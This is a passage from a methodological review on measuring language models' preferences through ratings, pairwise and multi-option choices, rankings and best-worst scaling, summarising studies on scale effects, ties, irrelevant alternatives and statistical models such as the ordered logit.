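P(grade k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(u − c))

where u is the outcome's utility and c is the threshold at the top of grade k. Subtracting the result for one grade from the result for the next gives the probability of each grade. The *ordered probit* uses normal noise instead and makes very similar predictions.

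| Outcome | Grade without noise | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vaccine | 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 2.59 |
| B: library | 3 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 2.32 |
| C: free hour | 2 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| D: lost painting | 1 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.67 |

The vaccine now gets the top grade in 74% of trials and the library in 59%, so enough repeated ratings would reveal their order. A language model that answers the same way every time is therefore a bigger problem for ratings than for pairwise choices, because its ratings tie all outcomes within a grade, while its pairwise choices still order them. If A gets a 3 in every trial, its best-fitting utility is infinite, as it is for an outcome that wins every comparison.

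The researcher estimates the utilities and the thresholds together. The zero of the utility scale is arbitrary, as it is for pairs. The units differ because a pair choice involves the noise of two outcomes and a rating involves the noise of only one. If the noise is normal and equally large in both formats, a utility gap of 1 in a standard pair model becomes 1.41 in a standard ordered probit. Comparing the two sets of utilities therefore requires rescaling them first.

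### Averages and unequal steps

Averaging the numbers without modelling thresholds is simpler, but it treats every step on the scale as equal. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Baby Bear*, a study of human annotators, that the distance from "moderately negative" to "strongly negative" may not match the distance from "slightly negative" to "moderately negative". Suppose a language model gives the vaccine a 7 in half the trials and a 5 in the other half, and always gives the library a 6. Both average 6, but if the step from 6 to 7 covers a much wider range of utilities than the step from 5 to 6, the vaccine should rank higher. Averages also change less with utility near the ends of a scale. In the table, the utilities are evenly spaced, but the average falls by only about a quarter of a grade from A to B, compared with about a third from B to C.

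Thresholds can also differ between language models. Without noise, a second model with the same utilities but thresholds at 1.2 and 1.9 would grade the four outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 1 instead of 3, 3, 2 and 1. Its average grade would be lower even though its utilities are the same. Han and colleagues describe this problem in human reviewers, where one gives five stars to anything that isn't bad and another gives them only to products that exceed expectations.

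Language models use different parts of the scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had several models grade the same texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8, and the grades of different models often agreed only moderately, even within one model family. An ordered logit can give each model its own thresholds, but this alone does not make the models comparable, because a model with slightly higher utility for every outcome produces the same ratings as one with slightly lower thresholds. To separate the two, the researcher has to assume that some outcomes have the same utility for both models.

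### Ties and bunching

Short scales make ties unavoidable. If a language model spread Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes evenly over seven grades, about 14% of pairs would tie. If it gave 300 of them the same grade, that grade alone would produce ties in 36% of pairs. This bunching, which survey researchers call *heaping*, is common in model ratings.

A longer scale helps less than expected because models favor some numbers over others. Licht and colleagues note that models often choose multiples of 5 or 10 on scales from 0 to 100. Training data may be one cause. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while 24 and 26 percent appear about one million times each. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, counted ties when models separately graded two replies to the same prompt.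 They took each model's most likely grade as its score. GPT-4o tied 17% of the pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, the longer scale reduced ties from 35% to 24%.

Pairwise comparisons can reveal some of the differences that ratings hide. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B grade replies on a five-point scale and also compare them directly. The grades conflicted with the comparisons for 23% of pairs. That figure includes outright reversals, pairs with equal grades where one reply won the comparison, and pairs with different grades where the comparison was a tie. The researchers attribute the conflicts mainly to coarse grades. Their method, which uses a finer scale and averages the grades weighted by the model's probability for each, reduced the rate to 15%.

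### The probabilities behind the printed number

When a language model prints a 6, it may have given almost as much probability to a 7. Suppose that for the vaccine it puts 0.6 on 6 and 0.4 on 7, and for the library 0.6 on 6 and 0.4 on 5. The most likely grade is 6 for both, but if we weight each grade by its probability, the averages are 6.4 and 5.6. Licht and colleagues write the weighted average as

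score = Σ s·P(s) / Σ P(s)

where s runs over the permitted grades. The denominator corrects for the probability that the model gives to other tokens, such as the first word of a refusal.

The calculation is easiest when each grade is a single token. Licht and colleagues chose a scale from 1 to 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. When they tried GPT-4o, its interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for most texts at least one of the nine grades was missing. A missing grade is probably too unlikely to change the average much.

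Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the weighted average was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. One of their datasets, RewardBench, contains 2,985 pairs of replies in which the better reply is known. When the models rated each reply separately without first writing an explanation, using the weighted average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. Among the pairs that GPT-4o had tied, the weighted average was higher for the better reply 72% of the time. Since a tie counts as half a correct answer, breaking ties accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 points gained by GPT-4o and 6.7 of the 7.1 gained by Llama.

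If the model writes an explanation before the grade, much of the benefit of using a weighted average disappears, because the probabilities concentrate on the grade that the explanation supports. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the grade distribution fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. The accuracy of the weighted average also fell, from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama but only from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o. A researcher who wants both reasoning and fine-grained scores could average over many separate runs.

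The weighted average still treats the grades as evenly spaced numbers. To avoid that assumption, the researcher can fit an ordered logit directly to the probabilities, as if they were proportions from repeated trials.

### What happens when the scale changes

Scores can depend on the scale even after the researcher converts them to a common range. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, measured this effect by having five models grade the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from US news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, all at their lowest reasoning setting.

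The researchers made 16 versions of the scale by varying three features. The model could use decimals or only whole numbers, the scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and it was either centred on zero (such as −5 to +5) or had no negative numbers (such as 0 to 10). They rescaled all scores to a range of 0 to 1, then compared versions that differed in only one feature.

| Feature changed | Average shift in score | Texts that moved to a different third of the scale |
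|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Centred on zero or not | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding explains some of this. A text that would score 0.7 with decimals must get 0.5 or 1 on a three-point scale of whole numbers. But on a 21-point scale, rounding can move a score by at most 0.025, and switching between decimals and whole numbers still moved scores by 0.078. Wording may explain part of the rest, since the whole-number prompts also named intermediate grades such as "slightly" or "strongly". Random sampling probably contributed too, because the three open models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the figures do not subtract the variation between repeated runs on the same scale.

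The effect varied by task. Depending on the feature, 29% to 40% of the toxicity scores moved to a different third of the scale, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. Negative numbers caused much of the shift in toxicity scores. When decimals were allowed, about half of the comments landed in the top third of scales centred on zero, compared with 12% to 22% on scales without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues think the models treated 0 as "not toxic". A mildly toxic comment might then get a 1 on both a scale from −5 to +5, where it converts to 0.6, and a scale from 0 to 10, where it converts to 0.1. In an older survey experiment that the researchers cite, people similarly chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 instead of from 0 to 10.

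A preference scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for" runs between two opposites, as sentiment does, so it may show the smaller effects found for sentiment. A question about how much the model would enjoy an hour of free writing runs from nothing to a great deal, so its ratings might behave more like toxicity ratings. The study does not test either guess on a preference task.

Raising the three open models' reasoning effort barely helped. From the lowest of three levels to the highest, the average shift fell by 0.009 for decimals, 0.006 for the number of points and 0.016 for centring on zero. The share of texts that changed thirds fell by 1.1 percentage points for decimals and 2.6 for centring. It did not change measurably for the number of points, although it rose from 19.1% to 22.0% for Qwen3.8 27B. Detailed scoring criteria also made almost no difference.

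There does not seem to be one best range. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested scales that started at 1 and ended at 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100, again for judging texts. Each of the five scales agreed best with human ratings in at least one of the 30 combinations of dataset and model. Choosing the scale for each combination on a separate set of labelled texts improved the results, but a study of preferences has no correct labels to choose by. Jo and colleagues' advice to repeat the analysis on at least one other scale is easier to follow.

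### Direct scores and pairwise comparisons

Licht and colleagues also tested whether ratings or pairwise choices give better measurements in another judging task. They used 334 survey answers expressing different degrees of fear about immigration, 935 US Senate campaign advertisements that varied in negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings that ranged from fact-finding to grandstanding. Human annotators had already compared these texts in pairs, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to those choices to get reference scores. Five open-weight language models, with up to 72 billion parameters, then rated texts from 1 to 9 and chose between them in pairs. The researchers fitted a second Bradley–Terry model to the language models' pairwise choices.

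Pairwise comparisons gave better measurements than the printed ratings, which bunched around a few numbers. But probability-weighted ratings ordered the texts about as well as pairwise comparisons or better, especially when the prompt included five examples with answers. The table gives the five-example results for Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model. The error is the typical distance between the measured scores and the reference scores, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

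| Texts | Rank correlation, weighted ratings | Rank correlation, pairs | Error, weighted ratings | Error, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Weighted ratings order the texts better than pairwise choices do for all three kinds of text, but pairwise choices come closer to the reference distances for two of them. The comparison of distances may favor pairwise choices, because the reference scores come from pairwise choices and the same statistical model. Still, a good order does not guarantee good distances. On the advertisements, for example, Llama 3.3 70B reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with an error of 0.25. It gave its grades such high probability that weighting barely smoothed the scores, which stayed bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1.

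The five examples make this result hard to apply to preferences. They show the model how to use the scale in a judging task, but in a preference task an example such as "a library opens: 6" would tell the model what to prefer. However, ratings did at least as well as pairs even without the examples. Qwen 2.5 32B then had rank correlations of 0.71, 0.87 and 0.58 using weighted ratings, and 0.68, 0.85 and 0.51 using pairs.

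### Strength and the neutral point

Differences between ratings are a reliable measure of strength of preference only if the scale's steps are equal. One way to check this is to have the model choose within two pairs of outcomes rated one point apart, such as a 7 and a 6, and a 3 and a 2. If the steps are equal and the noise is similar, the model should choose the higher-rated outcome about equally often in both pairs.

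In an ordered logit, the neutral point is a band between two thresholds. If the middle grade of the three-point scale is labelled "neutral", the band runs from 0.35 to 1.04, so the free hour is neutral, the vaccine and the library are good, and the lost painting is bad. This labelling gives the utilities a zero point, which they otherwise lack, provided that the model uses the middle grade for outcomes it is indifferent to.

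A model can answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 9 for reasons other than indifference. Jo and colleagues' prompt for political leaning told the models to use the midpoint for texts that were neutral, mixed, balanced or unclear. If a preference prompt allows the same uses, a model may answer 5 because it sees both benefits and harms in an outcome, because it finds the description vague or because it is indifferent. A model trained to avoid stating preferences may pick 5 as a substitute for declining, or give whichever answer seems socially desirable. A model may also use 5 for outcomes it treats as average. On a scale from 1 to 10, 5 is slightly below the midpoint of 5.5.

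An average of 5 is even more ambiguous, because a model that answers 1 in half the trials and 9 in the other half has the same average as one that always answers 5. The full distribution distinguishes these cases. Separate scales for good and bad seem a less promising alternative, because they made human annotators less consistent when Han and colleagues tried them with product reviews. Agreement between raters using labelled grades fell from 0.74 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement.

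When the model rates its own state, the number may also reflect the tone of the conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numeric self-reports, includes questions about how happy the model is right now and how happy the assistant and the user seem. If these ratings rise and fall together, the model's self-report adds little to what a reader could infer from the text.

### A reference point from choices

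Choices can also provide a reference point if the prompt includes an opt-out. The researcher might offer the vaccine, the lost painting and a third option, "neither happens", and fit a utility to the third option like any other. Suppose its weight is 2, the same as the free hour's. Under the logit, the model then chooses the vaccine with probability 8/11, or 0.73, the opt-out with 0.18 and the lost painting with 0.09. Subtracting the opt-out's utility from the others gives 1.39 for the vaccine, 0.69 for the library, 0 for the free hour and −0.69 for the lost painting. The signs now show whether the model prefers each outcome to going without it.

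The wording of the opt-out matters because a model may use it to avoid answering. Suppose it does this in 20% of trials, whatever the outcome. A model that is indifferent to the free hour would then accept it in 40% of direct choices against the opt-out instead of 50%, which would make the free hour look bad. A separate option for declining to answer would reduce this confusion. The prompt should also describe the alternative concretely, for example as "the museum keeps the painting".

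This design compares an outcome with its absence, which may not be neutral. A model may prefer a mildly unpleasant conversation to none, which would give the conversation a positive utility even if the model rates it below the midpoint. *AI Wellbeing* uses a different zero point. Williams writes that Ren and colleagues used it to give experiences positive or negative utilities, whereas an opt-out shows only whether the model would choose to have the experience.

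## What happens when a model compares more than two outcomes at once?

Multi-option choice, full ranking and best-worst scaling all put three or more outcomes into one prompt. The researcher has to decide which outcomes to group together, how to order them, and how to handle replies that don't follow the instructions. The model's preference between two outcomes might also change when the prompt includes others, which isn't a concern with pairs.

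### Choosing a favourite from several

A researcher can fit four outcomes in one prompt but has to divide several hundred into smaller sets. The division matters because when the model picks only its favourite from a set, the researcher doesn't learn how it would order the rest. If a lost painting and an asteroid impact always appear alongside something pleasant, the model will never pick either, and the researcher can't tell which of the two it prefers. Some sets therefore need to contain only outcomes that the model dislikes.

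The order within each set needs planning too. Rotating four outcomes (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts each of them in each position once, but B comes straight after A in three of the four lists. In the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each outcome still takes each position once and also comes straight after each of the others once. For longer lists, it is simpler to shuffle the outcomes randomly in every prompt.

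Some replies will not contain a permitted label. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models pairs of investments and measured how much probability each model assigned to the two labels. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens, and the other models gave 10% or less. Discarding such replies is harmless only if they are equally likely whatever the model prefers.

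### What an extra option does to the odds

The logit assumes that the odds between two outcomes stay the same when a third is added. Buchanan and Foster tested this by asking each model to choose "your annual financial portfolio" from options that differed in expected return and risk. For example, one option might return 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. In some cases they added a third portfolio that had a lower return and a higher risk than both. Nobody who likes returns and dislikes risk should want this third portfolio, so adding it gives no reason to reconsider the original two.

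In other respects the models chose sensibly. All 12 favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts, and at least 86% of the groups of three that could have revealed a cycle had none. The odds of choosing one option over another were much less stable when a third was added. On Buchanan and Foster's index, 1 means the third option left those odds unchanged and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, GPT-4o 0.30, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.50 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.92. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that changes in strength affect the model's choice only when two options are close.

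The differences between models are hard to interpret because the index gives lower scores to models with firmer preferences. It measures changes in log-odds, and the same change in utility moves the log-odds further in a model that answers more decisively. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how far each model's log-odds move per unit of utility, and their estimates range from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. Ranking the seven open-weight models by this figure almost exactly reverses their ranking by the index, so Gemma may have the lowest score mostly because it is the most decisive. The five proprietary models do not follow this pattern, but their figures come largely from repeated sampling, which measures extreme odds poorly.

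Removing an option can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to language models. On the question "How important is family in your life?", it describes a model that gives 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". If the barely used answer "not at all important" were removed, those figures might become 75% and 15%. The odds of the first answer against the second would then fall from 12 to 5. The labelled grades of a rating scale can therefore also influence one another.

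Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) report the most careful test of this effect in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*. They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Jev had to pick the right category for a short message, such as a question to a bank. They first offered only the right category and its strongest rival, then added a third category. They ran every set twice to subtract random variation, and they used every order of the three options.

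Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original two, typically by 22% to 68%. Even a category from an unrelated subject did so, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. The effect grew with the length of the list, and with 255 options the odds typically changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8. An added option that resembled one of the original two had a larger effect when it came first, so shuffling the options averages the distortion across positions but does not fully remove it.

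Rajput and colleagues also tested near-duplicates, like the two malaria vaccines, by adding a paraphrase of the wrong category. Luce's formula predicts that the right category's average probability would drop from 0.656 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.640. The paraphrase took most of its share from the category it duplicated, as one would expect of a second vaccine. In a small generative model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by contrast, the paraphrase left the average odds between the original two categories nearly unchanged, as Luce's formula predicts, but adding any option moved individual odds by a factor of two to three. This model chose the right category over its rival only 55% of the time, so its answers were close to guesses.

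Adding options can shift the odds between the right answer and its rival in either direction. With Jev, long lists of unrelated categories shifted the odds against the right answer. In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which repeated the test on an open classification model, the right answer's lead over its rival grew as the list became longer. Noise alone would always move the odds towards even, so it cannot explain that growing lead.

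*Rigel-Ladon* also reports a more serious problem with predicting choices from pairs. In 22% to 38% of the cases where the model chose a wrong answer from a long list, the right answer would still have won every pairwise comparison. Under Luce's formula, an option that wins every pair must also be the most likely choice from the full set. A language model could also prefer the vaccine to each other outcome and still choose something else from the whole list. Neither classification study shows how often this happens with preferences.

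Asking about each option separately can avoid these effects. When Rajput and colleagues replaced the list with one yes-or-no question per category, the other options no longer affected the answers, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. Listing the categories together evidently helped the model tell them apart.

### Full rankings and their failures

A full ranking requires more output than any other format, so it can fail in more ways. The reply can omit an outcome, repeat one or include one that was not in the prompt. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, asked three models to order 40 objects in a car by their relevance to the driver, in 23 situations such as a trip to a park in the rain. GPT-4 returned a valid list in seven situations, Gemini Pro in two and Llama 2 70B in none. The other lists were invalid mainly because they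 did not include all the objects. These models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably copy a list of 40 more reliably.

Short lists cause fewer problems. In the workshop paper *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had models rank four options and found repeated items in fewer than 1% of replies. A researcher with many outcomes can therefore use several short lists that overlap. Asking for labels instead of full descriptions also makes mistakes easy to detect, since a program only has to check that each label appears once.

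An invalid list still contains information, but using it requires an assumption. Putting an omitted outcome at the bottom assumes that the model left it out because it preferred the others. Ranking only the listed outcomes assumes that the omission had nothing to do with preference. Discarding the whole reply can bias the results. For example, GPT-4's seven valid lists respected 94% of the strict preferences Karnysheva and colleagues specified for a model user, compared with 85% for scores from pairwise comparisons, but the pairwise figure covers all 23 situations, and the seven that produced valid lists may have been easier.

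A valid ranking can also hide inconsistency, because it always forms a single order, while answers to separate pairs can form a cycle. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) calculated the smallest share of pairwise answers that would have to be removed for the rest to fit a single order. With several prompts combined, it was 17% for numbers, 9% for cities and 7% for names. Some of this conflict comes from answers that changed when the two items swapped places. If the same model ranked the cities in one list, its reply would show none of this conflict. Researchers would have to repeat the ranking with the outcomes shuffled and compare the results to find it.

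### Reversing the list

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models' rankings stay the same when the question is asked differently. They used 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, so this is again a judging task. Five models ranked the four answers to each question at a temperature of zero. In one test, the researchers asked for a ranking that started with the most favored answer and, separately, for one that started with the least favored. In another, they showed the answers two at a time in both orders. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the two replies agreed. Its last row shows the rates for random answers.

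| Model | Same choice from a pair in both orders | Same favourite in both rankings | Same complete ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6 | 73.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 73.4 | 70.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 82.8 | 70.7 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.0 | 61.4 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 85.4 | 44.6 |
| Random | 50 | 25 | 4 |

GPT-4o was the model most likely to keep the same favourite when the direction of the ranking changed, but also the most likely to change its choice when the two options in a pair swapped places. A model that is consistent on one test may therefore be inconsistent on another.

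Although the rates for complete rankings were low, the lower ranks were not guesswork. When GPT-4o kept the same favourite, it also kept the same second choice 72% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers. Preferences might produce a clearer order than MMLU questions do. An MMLU question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a model may have little reason to put one wrong answer above another. There are real differences between all four of the vaccine, the library, the free hour and the lost painting.

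Asking for a ranking can also change which answer a model puts first. When Zhao and colleagues asked only for the best answer, four of the five models were right about five or six percentage points more often than when they ranked all four answers. GPT-4o did better when ranking, with 83.7% correct compared with 78.1% for a single choice.

The models scored between 89 and 97 out of 100 on transitivity, which was tested on their pairwise choices, not their rankings. Random answers would score 59. Most of the choices therefore fit a single order, though Zhao and colleagues call the result poor.

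Their test of irrelevant alternatives is harder to interpret. They removed one of the four answers, asked for a new ranking of the other three, and scored how similar it was to the old one, with 100 meaning identical orders. Scores ranged from 65 for Llama 3 70B to 81 for GPT-4o when they removed a wrong answer, and from 50 to 66 when they removed the right one. The paper gives no score for random rankings. If the score counts insertions and deletions, as its formula suggests, two random orders of three items would average 67. Every model would then have scored below chance when the right answer was removed, which is implausible. Something other than preference, such as new letters for the remaining answers, may have lowered the scores.

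These are early results on old models. Buchanan and Foster's tests on newer models also found few cycles but unstable odds. However, those tests had models choose one option and included no rankings.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, the model picks only the best and worst outcomes in a set, which gives most of the information in a full ranking. The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed the format in 1991, according to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), which used it to measure emotion in text. Sets of four are the most common. If A is best and D is worst, A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, which settles five of the six pairs. In a set of k outcomes, the best one settles k − 1 pairs and the worst settles another k − 2, for a total of 2k − 3. This covers all three pairs in a set of three, five of six in a set of four, seven of ten in a set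 of five and nine of 15 in a set of six. Larger sets therefore settle more pairs per answer but also leave more unsettled.

Unlike the other formats, best-worst choice lets the model name the same outcome as both best and worst. If a program only counts the answers, the two votes cancel out and the outcome appears to rank in the middle. Researchers have to check for this explicitly, or prevent it by asking for the best outcome in one prompt and the worst of the remaining three in a second. If they use two prompts, they need to analyze the answers with one of the sequential probability models.

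### Building the sets

With more than a handful of outcomes, each set contains only a few of them, so the sets have to overlap. *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best-Worst Scaling* (2017) builds random sets of four that meet four conditions:

- No two sets contain the same four items.
- No item appears twice in a set.
- Every item appears in about the same number of sets.
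- Every pair of items appears together about equally often.

Perfect balance is possible only for certain numbers of outcomes. Thirteen outcomes, for example, can be arranged in 13 sets of four so that each outcome appears four times and meets each of the others exactly once. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. Covering every pair of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes would take at least 20,792 sets of four. *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022) used an algorithm that searches for the fewest sets of four that cover all the pairs, but most studies don't attempt full coverage.

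Best-worst studies use only a small fraction of the possible sets. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025) cites a market-research rule that each respondent should see every item three to five times. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) recommends 1.5 to 2 sets of four per item, so that each item appears six to eight times. For 500 outcomes, that means up to 1,000 sets. Each outcome appears with at most 24 of the other 499, and about 95% of pairs never appear together.

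Two outcomes that never appear in the same set can still be compared through outcomes that the sets share. If the model ranks the library above the lost painting in one set and the lost painting above a flooded road in another, the library should rank above the flooded road. This works only if a chain of shared outcomes connects all the sets. If half the outcomes never appear with the other half, no calculation can put the two halves on one scale.

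Overlapping sets also make it easier to balance positions. An outcome that appears in eight sets of four can take each position twice without repeating any set in a different order.

### Counts or a fitted model

The simplest way to score the answers is to count:

score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

The score runs from −1 for an outcome the model always picks as worst to 1 for one it always picks as best. It needs no statistical software and is always finite, even if the model gives the same answer every time. But it doesn't account for which other outcomes were in the set. In this example, a model has answered two sets that share only the lost painting.

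| Outcome | First set | Second set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria vaccine | Best | Not shown | 1 |
| Library | Neither | Not shown | 0 |
| Free hour | Neither | Not shown | 0 |
| Lost painting | Worst | Best | 0 |
| Flooded road | Not shown | Neither | 0 |
| Collapsed bridge | Not shown | Neither | 0 |
| Asteroid impact | Not shown | Worst | −1 |

Five outcomes tie at 0, although the answers rank the library and the free hour above the lost painting, and the lost painting above the road and the bridge. A model fitted with a prior, which keeps the utilities finite, recovers this order.

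This follows from the MaxDiff formula, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is the utility of the best outcome minus the utility of the worst, minus a term that depends only on the set. When these logarithms are summed over all the answers, each outcome's utility is multiplied by its number of best votes minus its number of worst votes. The fit therefore takes only these differences from the answers, as the simple score does. It does better only because it also accounts for which outcomes appeared together.

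If the sets are well balanced and each outcome appears often, all the outcomes are compared with similar alternatives, and counts should be enough to rank them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite earlier work in which counts and fitted models gave similar results. Fitting a model is better when outcomes appear only a few times or when the researcher needs to know how far apart they are as well as their order. It is essential if the researcher chooses sets as the study goes on, as Mazeika and colleagues did with pairs. Grouping outcomes of similar utility would push all their counts towards 0, because each outcome would be compared only with others about as strong.

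*Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) names two common fitting methods, the multinomial logit and hierarchical Bayesian estimation. The hierarchical method estimates utilities for each respondent but pulls them towards the group's average when that respondent has given few answers. A researcher could treat several language models or prompt wordings as the respondents.

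### Reliability with human annotators

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the best-known comparison of best-worst scaling and ratings. People judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version, 20 people rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, 10 people named the most positive and most negative term in each of 6,414 sets of four terms. Each version produced about 64,000 answers.

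To measure reliability, they split the answers at random into two halves, scored the terms separately from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider with fewer answers, and best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many answers as ratings to reach 0.95. The gap was also much wider for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Using all the answers, the two formats' rankings correlated at 0.93.

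However, one best-worst answer covers four terms, while one rating covers only one. In each half of the data, ratings reached a reliability of 0.95 with ten answers per term. Best-worst scaling needed only three answers per term, but with four terms in each answer, every term appeared 12 times. The two formats were therefore about equally reliable per appearance, and best-worst scaling needed fewer answers because each one judged four terms at once. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open how much more effort a best-worst question takes.

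Some of the advantage of best-worst scaling may not carry over to language models. People use rating scales differently from one another, and they also change their minds. When the same person rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time. A single language model at a low temperature will mostly give the same rating each time, so its ratings can be highly reliable, but they can still contain many ties. Best-worst scaling would therefore help mainly by separating outcomes that the model rates the same.

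### Best-worst scaling with language models

In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025) used language models as judges in a best-worst task. In 1845, the Bavarian government asked 119 forestry offices how common 44 kinds of animal were in their districts. The foresters answered in their own words. One wrote that the lynx very rarely crossed over from Tyrol, and another that ducks covered the local rivers in whole swarms. The researchers wanted to turn these remarks into numbers.

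They took 1,000 of the texts and made 2,000 sets of four, with each text in exactly eight sets. GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Ministral 8B picked the texts in each set that described the most and the least abundance. Seven graduate students each did the same for one of two samples of 50 sets. The table shows average agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

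| Who is compared | Best | Worst | Best and worst together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| A student and Ministral 8B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| A student and GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| A student and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The two larger models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The students' agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.43 for the combined answer, which means that two students chose the same best and the same worst text in roughly half of the sets. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with each other more than with any student, which Haider and colleagues think could mean either that the task is easier for language models or that the two models are alike.

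Haider and colleagues scored the texts by counting. Each text appeared eight times, so its score could take only 17 values, and many of the 1,000 texts still tied. A fitted model could separate some of the tied texts by accounting for the other texts in each set.

### Models' own preferences and values

No published study appears to have used true best-worst scaling or a direct full ranking to measure a language model's own preferences or values. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as best-worst scaling, but its prompts are pairwise forced choices. The researchers gave four models 472 moral scenarios in Chinese, each with two options, and asked for one choice and a firmness score from 1 to 3. In one scenario, a mother must decide whether to enter a sham marriage to get medical treatment for her child.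 According to an appendix, best-worst scaling normally works with groups of items, but the researchers instead derived pairs from the chosen options.

Each option stood for one or two moral principles, such as honesty or family, so a choice counted as a win for one principle over another. Liu and colleagues combined these wins into a ranking of principles with a method based on Luce's model. In ChatGPT's ranking, caution comes first and material benefits come last. The scoring makes such rankings look more decisive than the answers were. The researchers dropped choices with the lowest firmness score and choices that changed with the order of the options, which probably removed many close choices. When two principles each won some scenarios against the other, the researchers kept only the difference in wins, so 60 wins against 51 counted the same as nine wins against none.

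*Measuring the Machine* comes closer to a choice among many values. One World Values Survey question asks people to pick the five most important qualities for a child to have from a list of ten. The study showed each model all ten and counted the five with the highest probabilities as its selection. This assumes that the second most likely answer would become the most likely if the first were removed. That is doubtful, because removing an answer changed the probabilities elsewhere in the study.

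The closest method to a full ranking is indirect. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) asked models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments on a dilemma, starting with those that reflected the values they preferred most. GPT-4o then identified the values behind each argument from a list of 301, and the order of the arguments served as the order of preference. Because the models chose which values to mention, a value might be missing because the model ranks it low or because it did not consider it. The order may also partly reflect writing habits, such as opening with the argument that is easiest to explain.

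## Which response biases change with the format?

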